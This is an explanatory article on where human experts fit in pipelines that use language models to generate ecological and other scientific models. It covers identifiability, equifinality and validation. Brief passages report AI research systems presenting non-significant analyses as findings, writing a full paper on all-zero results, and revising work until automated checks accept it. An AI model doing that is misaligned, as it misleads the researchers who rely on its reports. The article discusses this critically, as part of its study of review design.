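# Expert review of AI-generated scientific models: where to place it and what it can verify

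## How AI-assisted modelling works and where an expert can step in

A scientific model is a set of equations or a piece of code that represents how a system works. Ecologists, epidemiologists and materials scientists use such models to explain what they observe, make predictions and answer what-if questions. Writing one by hand requires specialists and a lot of time. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft both the equations and the code, and other software can check that the result runs and matches the measurements. Teams often ask a human expert to judge whether the parts of the model correspond to anything in nature and whether the model is good enough for the decision it will inform.

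The pipeline is the sequence of steps from the modelling question to a model released for use. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, divide it into specification, input modelling, execution, experimentation, verification and validation, and output analysis. AI can be used at any of these stages, and Feldkamp and colleagues place its roles on a continuum from assisting the modeller to replacing them almost completely.

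### One pipeline, step by step

AI for Models of Ecosystems (AIME), which researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO presented in 2025, lies towards the replacement end. People supply measurements over time, such as yearly counts of a species, and AIME infers equations that could have produced them. *Data-Driven Discovery of Mechanistic Ecosystem Models with LLMs*, the preprint that introduced AIME, describes how it combines LLMs with evolutionary optimisation, a search method modelled on natural selection.

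The process starts when the LLM proposes candidate equations. A toy model of coral and the starfish that eat it, far simpler than anything a reef manager would use, could look like this:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) − gCS

dS/dt = egCS − mS − pFS

Here C is coral cover, S is the density of starfish and F is the density of fish that eat starfish. Coral grows at rate r towards a maximum K, and starfish eat it at rate g. The factor e converts eaten coral into new starfish. Starfish die at rate m, and the fish eat them at rate p.

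Next, software fits the equations by adjusting r, K, g and the other numbers until the model's curves run as close as possible to the measured ones. The software keeps the candidates that fit well, the LLM varies and recombines them, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developers assess the best candidates on held-out data, measurements the search never used. A model that merely matched random fluctuations in its training data will tend to do badly on this test.

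*LLM-ODE* (2026) describes a different system built on the same idea and gives a detailed example of the selection step. Several populations of equations evolve in parallel on separate "islands". The LLM identifies patterns in the high-scoring equations and proposes ways to change and combine them. After a set number of rounds, the islands swap some equations at random to keep any population from getting stuck in one part of the search space. The program then discards the worse half of each population. The final selection balances accuracy against simplicity, with an accuracy threshold to prevent a short but wrong system of equations from being chosen.

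LLM-ODE also learns the equation for each variable separately, which makes the search much smaller. In the toy model, the same g appears in both equations, because the coral lost in the first is the coral that starfish eat in the second. A search that treats the equations separately can give g a different form in each, so someone has to add a check for this or notice the mismatch.

AIME's developers tested it on two marine cases. The first is a nutrient-phytoplankton-zooplankton model, a standard exercise in oceanography in which microscopic plants take up nutrient, microscopic animals graze on the plants, and waste and dead matter return nutrient to the water. The relationships are known in advance, so AIME's results can be checked against them. The preprint reports "almost perfect recovery" of the known dynamics by the best models, and strong predictive performance.

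The second case is the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral and has broken out repeatedly on the Great Barrier Reef over the past four decades. The team aimed for what fisheries scientists call a model of intermediate complexity, which keeps only the key ecological processes. *Marine Ecosystem Modelling with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Spillias, Trebilco and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative AI can build and calibrate such a model "given effective prompting". According to the preprint, the best generated models "approached" models by human experts in capturing outbreaks, and predicted well on data not used to fit them.

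These are the developers' own assessments of the best models the search found, and they measure different things. Recovering a known set of relationships is evidence about the model's structure. A real reef has no such known set to check against, so capturing outbreaks there is mainly evidence about how well the model's curves fit the data. *Marine ecosystem modelling with generative AI*, a keynote abstract (Spillias, 2025), calls the models from both cases ecologically plausible and highly predictive, two claims that are best considered separately.

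### What there is to check

Modellers have a vocabulary for keeping them apart, and the starfish supplies an example of each term.

A model's *structure* is the parts and processes it contains and how they connect. Its *parameters* are the numbers in it, set from data or literature. The structure of CoCoNet, a reef model that CSIRO scientists built, includes coral, starfish, emperors and groupers (two kinds of large fish), cyclones, heat stress, the vessels that control starfish, and the links between them. One of its parameters is the number of days that drifting particles stay near a reef. CSIRO's *CoCoNet user guide and technical summary v3.4* (2025) explains that the modellers estimated this for 25 reefs by fitting a decay curve to the output of another simulation, then adopted a single relationship between retention time and reef size. A different relationship would shift the results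 but leave the structure unchanged, unlike removing emperors from the model.

*Verification* means checking that the code correctly implements the model as described. Suppose the description has emperor fish eating starfish, but the LLM writes a plus sign where the minus belongs. The program still runs, but predation now increases the starfish population. *Validation* means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. A model that predicts outbreaks three years late might be adequate for projecting coral cover to 2100 but useless for deciding where to send control vessels next season.

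In an *automated test*, software checks a model against a fixed pass criterion. For a starfish model, one test could require that coral cover never fall below zero, and another that the error on held-out years stay under a set limit. In CoCoNet, a reef has an outbreak when there are more than 15 starfish per hectare, so a test could also require the modelled density to exceed that threshold in the years when divers found outbreaks.

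Tests can also check a model's structure. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) describes an open project at the University at Buffalo that writes automated tests for AI modelling tools. Some of the tests use invented worlds whose variables are gibberish nouns, so that the LLM cannot rely on its training data and only one translation of the text into a model is correct. In one group of tests, the tool must add causal links to a partly built model. It passes if it adds each required link exactly once, keeps the existing links and adds no others.

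For the BEAMS tests on real systems, experts first agree on a bundle of variables and causal links that any sound model of the subject must have. The software then checks that a model includes all of them and that each link has the right sign. A starfish bundle, for example, might include the link "more emperors, fewer starfish". The tests ignore anything extra because several valid models can represent the same text. That is reasonable, but a model with all the required links and one absurd link would pass. The tests also show that experts can add their knowledge to a pipeline by writing a test before any model exists.

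*Face validity* is the judgement of knowledgeable people that a model's structure and behaviour look reasonable. For example, an ecologist might watch starfish numbers in a simulated outbreak climb for some years and crash once the coral has gone, and judge that real outbreaks follow this pattern. This check is informal, but people use it because standard error measures are limited. *LLM-based Evaluation Policy Extraction for Ecological Modeling* (2025) describes visual inspection of predicted time series as a common way to assess ecological models, and points out that each standard error measure captures only one aspect of a curve. Such measures can miss whether seasonal cycles line up or how the system responds to extreme weather.

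*Structural plausibility* is narrower and concerns whether the model's parts and connections agree with what is known about the real mechanism. For example, a generated model might use a sine wave in the starfish equation to produce outbreaks on a fixed schedule, with no role for food or predators. Its curves might look fine to the ecologist, but its structure would still be indefensible. *NIMMGen* (2026), which covers generated models that mix mechanistic equations with neural networks, reports that LLMs may produce models that are "mathematically valid yet semantically incorrect". It addresses this with a verification agent, also an AI, that screens models for physical and semantic consistency.

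Face validity is a person's judgment that a model looks reasonable, whereas structural plausibility depends on how well the model's structure fits current knowledge. An expert can mistakenly judge a structure to be plausible.

### Five places for an expert

Feldkamp and colleagues note that the simulation researcher Osman Balci sees verification and validation as part of every stage of modelling, and objects to the many diagrams that draw them as a box near the end. A team can check a conceptual model, for example, before anyone has written code. A pipeline like AIME's has five natural places for an expert to step in, each with different material to work with.

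The earliest point where an expert can step in is the **written specification**. This is a few pages of prose, written before any equations, that set out the question, the intended use, the available data, and the species and processes that the model must or must not contain. In the usual practice, as Feldkamp and colleagues describe it, subject experts discuss mechanisms and assumptions, and modellers turn the discussion into a structured description. When an LLM does the modelling, much of this becomes the prompt. A starfish expert could insist at this stage that the model include emperor fish, because managers will want to ask about fishing.

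The contents of the specification can change the resulting model. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used an LLM-guided search to find models of a simulated zebrafish's neurons, once with structural constraints and once without. The researchers then ran one model from each search, starting with every neuron at its maximum. The model from the unconstrained search oscillated, unlike the true system. The model from the constrained search reproduced the true decay, including the difference between a swimming and a resting fish. This was a single test of two models in a simulated animal, so it shows that structural constraints can help but gives little evidence of how often they do.

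The next point where an expert can step in is the **proposed structure before fitting**. The expert has equations or a diagram of links, but no fitted numbers, curves or scores. The amount of reading depends on the system. The toy starfish model takes two lines, while *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) describes a search over simulator programs that run to hundreds of lines of code. An evolutionary search generates new structures in every round, so in practice the expert would see the opening candidates, a sample, or whatever exists when the team pauses the search.

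*AI-Driven Knowledge Synthesis for Food Web Parameterisation* introduces SPELL, a proof-of-concept companion to AIME whose results suggest what an expert reviewer might find. SPELL uses an LLM to sort species into groups and estimate who eats whom, which many ecosystem models need as input. In a comparison Spillias reports with an expert-built food web for the Great Australian Bight, it identified 85% of feeding links correctly and put 80% of diet proportions within 0.2 of the experts' values. That tolerance is wide, since a prey that makes up 10% of a predator's diet in the expert version could make up 30% in the generated one and still count as a match. When the team ran the pipeline repeatedly, the diet proportions were only 51–59% reproducible.

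The third place for review is the **model after automated tests**, when the search can still resume. The expert has several fitted candidates with their curves, their errors on held-out data and a list of passes and failures. If the best fit needs starfish that live for two centuries, something is wrong with the part of the model that uses that lifespan. Two candidates may also have nearly the same error even though only one includes predatory fish, because different structures can reproduce the same observations equally well.

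Expert sign-off, or end-of-pipeline review, usually means reviewing the **finished model before release**. The team has settled on one model, and the expert uses its equations, code, documentation and test results to decide whether to release it, return it or reject it. The review depends heavily on the quality of these materials. *An AI-Supported Platform for Marine Ecosystem Modelling* (Spillias, 2026) presents a desktop application in which users choose the region and the active species groups themselves, with an LLM assistant alongside. The application records data sources and the justification for each parameter, so a reviewer can look up why a growth rate has its value instead of seeing only the number.

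The last point at which an expert can step in is **each later use** of the model. The expert has the released model, its record, and a question that its builders may never have considered. Often this is an intervention question, which asks what would happen if part of the system changed. For example, did the fishing restrictions and no-take zones introduced on the Great Barrier Reef in 2004 hold back the starfish? In an account from the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), the CSIRO researcher Scott Condie explains that fish called emperors eat the starfish, and that in his team's model, protecting such fish likely averted a catastrophic tipping point. A model that contains no fish might forecast outbreaks well from coral cover and past starfish counts, but it would show no effect from the restrictions even if there was one, because nothing in it links fishing to starfish. A reviewer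 could rightly approve that model for forecasting, but someone has to review it again when the use changes.

### Two questions that get confused

Discussions of expert review tend to confuse two questions: whether automated tests alone are enough to release a model and, if they are not, whether expert review should be the last step.

Tests miss some implausible structures, which supports involving an expert somewhere in the process, but not necessarily to examine the finished model. An expert who writes the specification, or who supplies the list of required links for a test, also brings in knowledge that the software lacked. Metcalf and Schoenberg, for instance, call expert oversight "indispensable", but they recommend a modeller who stays involved and challenges premises throughout the modelling process.

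The two questions also need different evidence. Finding some generated models that pass the tests but that a competent ecologist can prove wrong is enough to show that tests are insufficient. Showing that the ecologist should come last requires comparing how many flaws remain when the same kind of expert spends the same number of hours on the specification in one group of projects and on the finished model in another.

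## Why different models can fit the same data

An ecologist needs information that the measurements don't provide to prove that a well-fitting model is wrong. Two models of a single animal population, both simple enough to solve by hand, show what that information might be and what happens when nobody has it.

### One curve, two explanations

Suppose a warden counts the animals on a fenced reserve every year. The herd grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at about 100. Let N be the number of animals. Model 1 attributes the slowdown to births, as rates per head per year:

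births = 0.5 − 0.004N, deaths = 0.1

Model 2 attributes it to deaths:

births = 0.5, deaths = 0.1 + 0.004N

In both models, births minus deaths equals 0.4 − 0.004N per animal, so the population stops growing when N reaches 100 animals.

| Herd size | Births, model 1 | Deaths, model 1 | Births, model 2 | Deaths, model 2 | Net growth, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
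| 50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both models predict that a herd of 10 will grow to about 45 after five years and 86 after ten. They therefore have exactly the same error on the data used to fit them and on any held-out years, so no test of fit can favour either one.

Suppose the managers want a smaller herd and consider a contraceptive that prevents half of all births. In model 1, the birth rate falls to 0.25 − 0.002N, which equals the death rate of 0.1 when N is 75. In model 2, the birth rate falls to 0.25, which equals the death rate of 0.1 + 0.004N when N is 37.5. The results differ because the full herd has 10 births a year in model 1 and 50 in model 2, so the same treatment prevents 5 births in model 1 and 25 in model 2. Similarly, an AI-generated loan simulator fits historical data but gets what-if questions wrong.

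The result also depends on how the modeller represents the treatment, so a reviewer of an intervention question has to check that too. If the modelled treatment lowers the 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves the crowding term unchanged, both models settle at 37.5.

A biologist can reject model 2 if she knows that females of this species skip breeding when crowded, while adults survive as well as ever. Knowing the animals' lifespan would also be enough to choose between the models, because at a herd size of 100 the average animal lives ten years in model 1 and two years in model 2. An ecologist who knows none of this may prefer the model that seems more natural to her, but she can't distinguish between them any better than the test can.

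The two models belong to a large family. *Inferring Density-Dependent Population Dynamics Mechanisms through Rate Disambiguation for Logistic Birth-Death Processes* (Huynh, Scott and Thomas, 2022) uses a number γ between 0 and 1 for the share of the crowding effect that acts on births. Model 1 has γ = 1 and model 2 has γ = 0. With γ = 0.5, the treated herd settles at 50. The baseline rates are just as uncertain. Births of 0.9 and deaths of 0.5 + 0.004N per head produce the same curve, but halving those births wipes out the herd, because 0.45 births per head are fewer than the minimum of 0.5 deaths.

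This matters to Huynh and colleagues because they study cells under drug treatment. Some antibiotics kill bacteria and others stop them dividing, and the two effects can produce the same population curve. They also found a way to separate births from deaths using counts alone. Real populations change by one individual at a time, so their numbers fluctuate around the smooth curve. If births and deaths are rates per individual, the average change over a short time Δt is (births − deaths) × NΔt, and the variance of the change is roughly (births + deaths) × NΔt. At 100 animals, the two rates add up to 0.2 in model 1 and 1.0 in model 2, so the variance is five times as large in model 2.

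In simulations, this method recovered both rates well. However, Huynh and colleagues used 100 simulated populations with 30 exact counts per unit of time over 3,000 units, or about nine million steps. A warden has far less data. Over a tenth of a year, the variance would be 2 in model 1 and 10 in model 2, and errors in two independent counts, each typically off by five animals, would add 50. The two models therefore remain indistinguishable with the counts that wildlife managers usually have.

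### When data leave a parameter open

A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect measurements of the quantities a team observes would determine its value. The herd's birth and death rates are not structurally identifiable from the smooth curve of N alone, however long the team records it, because adding the same amount to both rates leaves net growth unchanged. Counting newborns for one year would distinguish the two models, since a herd of 100 has 10 newborns in model 1 and 50 in model 2.

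In other cases, perfect data would distinguish the models but the available data do not. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that discovers equations, gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the values are 10,000 and about 10,004.6, a difference that slight noise would hide. At x = 2, they are 4 and about 4.7, so a team that could measure at small x would find the logarithm, which might matter scientifically.

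The toy starfish model has a similar weakness. Its starfish die at rate m + pF, where pF is the part due to predatory fish. If fish density F barely changed during the recorded years, software can estimate only the total, say 0.6 a year. Setting m to 0.5 and pF to 0.1 fits as well as setting m to 0.1 and pF to 0.5. But doubling the fish would raise the death rate to 0.7 with the first pair and to 1.1 with the second. The model would therefore be useless for deciding whether to protect fish, even if its structure were entirely right.

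Large models tend to have many parameters that the data constrain only loosely. Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models from systems biology, which studies networks of interacting molecules in cells. In every model, a few combinations of parameters largely determined the fit, while others could vary enormously with little effect, a pattern they called "sloppiness". They concluded that even large amounts of ideal time-series data would often leave many parameters poorly constrained. They also found that a model with imprecise parameters can still make precise predictions if those predictions depend on the combinations that the data fix.

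When different models can fit the same data, a strange parameter value is harder to interpret. If a fitted model gives starfish a lifespan of two centuries, the structure may be wrong, or lifespan may hardly affect the fit. Software can help by fixing the lifespan at a realistic value and refitting the other parameters. If the error barely rises, the strange value is not strong evidence against the structure.

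### Equifinality in working models

Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that hydrologists should expect many acceptable models of the same river or catchment. He uses *equifinality* to mean that different model structures, or different parameter sets within one structure, reproduce the same observations equally well. The idea already had a long history in the study of landforms, where similar hills can result from different processes. In one of Beven's examples, a model of soil acidification and water quality gave acceptable results with many randomly chosen parameter sets.

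Beven argues that different models can fit the same data because modellers add parameters faster than they collect data to calibrate them. Each process added to represent another hypothesis about how water moves brings more parameters to calibrate, often without any new measurements. Measurement errors make the problem worse. Even if a model were mathematically perfect, other models would fit equally well if the rainfall and river flow data both contained errors.

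Beven recommends keeping all the acceptable models and using the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Critics object that his method lets modellers choose subjectively what counts as acceptable, and one research group prefers to look for better ways to find the best model. Beven replies that which model looks best can change with the calibration data or the measure of error. For the herd, his approach is clearly more honest, since there is no single best model to find. But the spread covers only the models that someone thought to include.

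His advice suits AI pipelines well, because an evolutionary search like AIME's already generates many candidates. A team could keep every structure that fits acceptably, run the proposed intervention on each, and see whether the answers agree. If they do, it matters less which structure is right. If they range from 37.5 to 75, the team knows to ask an expert which structure is right.

Another option is a harder test, which is to check an equation's predictions outside the range of values used to fit it. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) also test equations this way in *Complex Equation Learner*, because many different expressions can fit data equally well. They treat low error outside that range as a practical sign that the software has found the true form. Kahlmeyer and colleagues show why this can work with a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object cooling down. It matched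 those minutes closely but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room.

Extrapolating beyond the observed range can reveal differences between models that fit the same data. The herd models agree at every size up to 125 animals, where births in model 1 reach zero. Above that size, a modeller would have to hold births at zero to keep them from going negative, and the models' predictions diverge. A herd of 200 would initially shrink at a rate of 0.1 a year in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2. Overstocking the reserve would therefore help distinguish the models, though people would probably object to it.

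### Why agreement is not proof

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They call such a proof "verification", which is a much stronger meaning than the usual one of checking code.

Part of their argument is about logic. If crowding reduces births as model 1 describes, the herd will level off at 100. The herd does level off at 100, but this doesn't prove that crowding reduces births, because model 2 makes the same prediction. Philosophers call this mistake affirming the consequent. Drawing the same conclusion from more observations of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

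A proof requires a closed system, in which people have established every component independently. Mathematics can meet this standard, but a groundwater model is an open system. It requires the properties of rock across a whole region, and geologists have measurements from only limited places, usually at a much smaller scale than the blocks in the model. The measurements also rest on assumptions. A failed prediction may therefore be due to the main hypothesis or to one of these assumptions, and a prediction may succeed because two errors cancelled out, often without anyone being able to tell.

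Oreskes and colleagues also question the common practice of calibrating a model on half the data and checking it on the rest. The model usually fails the check, they write, so modellers adjust it again, and the second half of the data becomes part of the calibration. Held-out data in an AI pipeline would lose their value in the same way if a team restarted the search after every poor score on them.

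In a post-audit, researchers return years later to check a model's forecasts against what happened. In a review of five post-audits, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, the model was based on a wrong concept of the system, or conditions changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen. Five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a model can match past data well and still forecast badly.

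The logical argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives someone approving a model no reason to distrust that model in particular. They accept that observations can support a model to varying degrees, with more numerous and varied observations supporting it more. Rykiel (1996) describes ecologists as divided over validation, with some calling it essential and others impossible. Much of that disagreement goes away if validating a model means showing that it suits its intended use, which does not require proving that the model is true.

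This argument limits what expert approval can mean. Oreskes and colleagues say that when two models fit equally well, only considerations outside the evidence, such as simplicity, elegance or personal preference, can decide between them. An expert adds evidence by supplying a further fact, such as the animals' lifespan, but not by preferring familiar equations. Even a well-informed expert is in a much stronger position to reject a model than to certify it, because one firm contradiction can rule out a model's structure, while a model that agrees with everything the expert knows may have rivals that do too.

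### Tests of structure and tests of behaviour

System dynamics, a tradition of modelling with stocks, flows and feedback loops, has tests aimed at this problem. In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests, which *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* groups into categories including model structure and model behaviour. Behaviour tests compare a model's output with observations, while structure tests compare its equations with what people know about the real system.

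Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, puts tests of a model's structure before tests of its output, an approach he developed further in a 1996 article. He argues that a critic can refute a model by showing that one of its equations conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the output matches the data perfectly. The field's motto is "right behavior for the right reasons". It makes sense to measure how accurately the model reproduces trends and cycles only once people have enough confidence in its structure. If the model fails at that stage, the modeller revises its parameters and leaves the structure alone. Most automated searches instead select for fit first and examine structure later.

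A reviewer can do some structure tests without running a simulation, by comparing each equation with observations of the particular system or with the general literature. For model 2, the reviewer would check whether deaths rise with crowding in this species. Other checks of this type include whether the units agree and whether an equation gives a sensible answer at extreme values. For example, model 1 gives −0.1 births per head at 150 animals, an error that a reviewer can notice without expertise in ecology.

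Barlas concedes that structure tests are often informal and hard to communicate. He therefore favours an intermediate approach: running a model under unusual conditions and using its behaviour to look for structural faults. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, he tried this on an invented epidemic, which he simulated to serve as reality. He then built three models of it with deliberate faults. All three reproduced the normal course of the epidemic well enough to pass standard behaviour tests.

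One model replaced births and deaths with a steady inflow of about 23 people a month. Its curve matched the "real" one almost as well as two runs of the real system matched each other. Barlas then prevented anyone from recovering in either system. In the real system, visible cases rose sharply and then fell, because people with visible symptoms had no children and the population shrank. In the faulty model, newcomers kept arriving, and cases kept cycling around a trend.

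Another model wrongly assumed that immunity lasts for life. To get repeated epidemics from it, Barlas had to tune its population growth to supply enough new people to infect. Halving fertility revealed the error. The real epidemics kept the same period and grew more slowly, while the model's cycle stretched from about 35 months to 60. When he removed population growth, the real system kept oscillating, but the model produced only one rise and fall.

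The demonstration shows convincingly what such tests can find, but Barlas planted the faults himself and could run "reality" under any conditions. He points out that in an actual project the analyst would have to use expert opinion, theory and published data to anticipate how the real system behaves under extreme conditions. Software can run the herd models with half the births and report 75 and 37.5, but someone still has to know which number is closer to the truth, or treat some animals to find out.

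### Three groups of claims

The claims in a model review fall into three groups, depending on what it takes to settle them.

| What can settle the claim | Claims about the herd | Claims about the starfish model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Both models give the same curve up to 125 animals | The error on held-out years is below the agreed limit |
| Established domain knowledge | Adults in a full herd live about ten years, if biologists have already measured this | Emperor fish eat starfish |
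| New data or an experiment | Crowding reduces births, in a species nobody has studied | Doubling the fish would cut outbreaks by a stated amount, when fish numbers never varied in the record |

Computation settles claims about the equations, the code and their fit to the existing data. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that people can verify code and numerical solutions with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. Software checks units better than an expert does by eye. Computation can also show that the data are not enough to answer a question, for example when two model structures fit equally well but respond differently to an intervention.

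Domain knowledge settles a claim when the relevant field already has a reliable answer. An expert can then catch a fault that every test of fit misses, but only if they know the particular fact or where to find it, and not everyone with the right job title will. Studies would have to measure how often real experts judge such claims correctly.

An expert who approves a model when nobody knows the answer is guessing. The expert can still help by recognising that the answer is unknown and finding the cheapest way to get it. For the herd, that might mean counting newborns for a year before paying for the contraceptive.

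A claim can move from one group to another. If the warden counts the newborns and publishes the result, the effect of crowding becomes domain knowledge for the next team. If an expert then writes a test for that effect, as the BEAMS developers do for required causal links, software can check every later model for it.

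## The case for and against putting review last

An expert who knows that emperor fish eat starfish could say so before anyone writes an equation, or could wait and check whether the finished model includes the fish. Waiting has advantages, including some that an earlier review can't offer. It also has drawbacks, which depend on how much computation it takes to fit the model and how the team chose it.

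### What the last reviewer has to work with

The main argument for reviewing last is that the expert sees the actual model. A specification for the herd might require only that growth slows as the reserve fills up, and both herd models satisfy it. Only the equations show whether crowding lowers births or raises deaths.

Generated code can also depart from a good specification. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong in the loan simulator mentioned earlier. Its LLM-written code read how long each applicant took to complete a form, then used one day for everybody. All the applicants in the records had taken exactly one day, so the mistake didn't affect the fit. An expert reading the process description would have found nothing wrong, but one reading the code could have noticed the unused durations.

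Teams also change models after an early review. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) states that modellers must repeat verification and validation whenever they change the model. If an ecologist approves a structure in March and the search rewrites an equation in April, her approval doesn't cover the new equation. Someone therefore has to review the model, or at least the changes, after the last edit.

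The last reviewer also has all the test results, but how much they show depends on which tests the team ran. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested simulators of factories, IT operations, and loan and pharmacy workflows on what-if questions. Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, or 4.4% of the total. When the researchers accepted answers only from programs that exactly reproduced the recorded history, 207 wrong answers remained. Their own software, Vouch, adds small tests of the kind of change the question involves. For example, it adds an hour to another applicant's work and checks that the output changes. With Vouch, 5 wrong answers remained, but it also withheld some correct ones, including 123 of the 2,052 that had passed the history check on the platform where most of the errors occurred.

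Another argument for reviewing last is that software can first remove simple errors, such as negative coral cover, that would otherwise take up an expert's time. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series*, describe expert assessment as slow, hard to scale and liable to differ between evaluators. Their automated alternative takes about 15 seconds per simulation run. By contrast, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI can reproduce published science, needed about ten hours of doctoral-level work per task, although that includes building the tasks as well as checking them.

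*OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system that revises each stage's output until coded checks accept it or the system runs out of steps. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results, typically because a draft presented a non-significant analysis as a finding. Only one rejection concerned a reported number missing from the program's output. Checks like these save a reviewer some tedious reading, but repeated revision also favours drafts that pass them for the wrong reasons.

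Tests can also reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own tests, of which 24 failed correct work and two passed incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the AI model in all but one case. An ecologist who sees only the scientific models that pass will miss any sound ones that a faulty test rejected, so she should also see a few of the rejected models.

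Finally, putting review last makes one person answerable for the release. Sargent argues that people are much more likely to accept a model if an independent third party has found it valid, which helps when the stakes are high or the results need public acceptance. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that turns a research idea into a finished paper, and recommends that humans remain responsible for the final claims.

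But signing a release doesn't reveal its flaws, and the signer doesn't have to do all the checking at the end. When a model is already complete, Sargent thinks it is usually best for independent reviewers to evaluate only the checks already done. An expert could therefore answer for a release by reviewing good records from earlier stages and what has changed since.

### What it costs to find a flaw late

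If the reviewer finds that the finished starfish model contains no fish, the team has to add them, refit the parameters and rerun the tests, and most of the original fitting is wasted. Sargent cites a 1986 account of third-party reviews of energy models, which concluded that a complete review after development is extremely costly and slow for what it achieves. He prefers independent reviewers to work alongside the developers, with each stage starting only after the previous one has met its requirements.

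Some AI pipelines allow for human review early for the same reason. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the scientist approves, revises or rejects a plan before the system sets up the computing infrastructure. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes a system in which an engineer can stop the work between any two stages, and so catch a bad code change before an expensive training run. These examples are design choices and don't show how much time early approval saves.

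How much work early review saves depends mostly on how long the model takes to fit. A computer can fit the toy starfish model in moments, so adding fish to it late would take little extra time. A late change to a reef simulator that takes weeks to calibrate would take much longer. As AI reduces the work of writing and fitting small models, avoiding wasted work becomes a weaker reason to review them early.

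However, refitting can't fix every problem discovered late. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the AI system compared eight ways of using held-out data to choose between models, and all eight gave results of zero. The system still wrote a complete paper. The paper passed the system's number check because the zeros were real measurements. A late reviewer could reject the paper or tone down its claims, but only a new experiment could supply the missing comparison. Similarly, an ecologist who learns at the end that fish numbers never varied in the record can't use that record to estimate the effect of fish. If she had learned this at the start, the team might have looked for reefs where the numbers did vary.

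A finished model may also *anchor* the reviewer, meaning that a first number or impression pulls her later judgement towards it. After seeing a curve closely fit 30 years of starfish counts, she may look for reasons why the equations make sense. If one of them contains a sine wave, she might think of a climate cycle that could justify it. Had someone asked her what drives outbreaks before she saw the model, she would probably have mentioned food and predators.

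The team can deal with some of this without moving the review by asking the expert to write down, before she opens the results, which processes are necessary and how the system should respond to a few interventions. Experiments on people checking automated work address whether such cues change what reviewers find.

Rejecting a finished model is also unpleasant and expensive, because the team has already spent most of its budget and managers may be waiting for a forecast. A reviewer who would readily have crossed out a line of the specification in week one now has to tell her colleagues to start again. She may instead approve the model with a list of reservations that her colleagues may not read.

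It helps to agree in advance on what counts as failure and to leave time to deal with it. Sargent recommends setting the required accuracy before development starts or very soon afterwards. *automodel* (Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI coding agents that search for models. Before the search, the researcher decides what properties a model may have and what evidence will serve as the final check. Like held-out data, that check stops being independent evidence if a poor result leads to more searching, so a late rejection can use up the team's best test as well as its time.

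The last objection is that the expert never sees the discarded alternatives. If births fall with crowding in the finished herd model, she can't tell from its equations that a rival model in which deaths rise instead fitted equally well. She may approve the model without realising there was a choice.

The team can fix this by keeping every structure that fits acceptably, as Beven recommends, and showing them all to the expert. The search in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* also weights the mechanisms it returns, so a reviewer can see which ones the data support, rule out or leave open. But the set includes only mechanisms the LLM proposed, which the paper acknowledges as a bottleneck. If the expert thinks of a missing mechanism after the search has ended, the team has to restart it.

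### Reviewing early or repeatedly

An expert who contributes early can influence every candidate. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024) asked an LLM to improve a standard predator-prey model under constraints written in plain language. One such constraint, that ecologists should find the model plausible, would be very hard to turn into a formal test. Virgolin and colleagues report an astronomy project in which researchers looked for a formula for how common galaxies of each mass are. The researchers set checks for physical sense and required a winning formula to do better on two versions of the same measurements.

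Some choices have to come early because the rest of the model depends on them. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a pipeline for economic theory, stops until the researcher has chosen an equilibrium concept, the definition of a stable outcome in the model. There is also a case for leaving the causal structure to experts, because Metcalf and Schoenberg found that AI modelling tools were worse at causal reasoning and at fixing quantitative errors than at discussion and basic qualitative tasks.

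But an expert's early mistakes also influence every candidate. If the ecologist wrongly insists that crowding reduces births, the search excludes model 2, and the final reviewer sees only variants of model 1. The same mistake at the end would affect only one model. Early review can also waste the expert's time. If she reads 200 initial candidates and the tests would have eliminated 180 of them, most of her reading was unnecessary.

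Repeated review gives the team more chances to catch a mistake before other work depends on it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends verification at every stage, partly by AI critics, to stop errors cascading. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes eleven experiments in which a researcher could redirect the AI during the work. The researcher sometimes switched datasets, questioned the baseline or noticed misidentified files. The paper credits these interventions with better and more defensible results, though this is a self-assessment.

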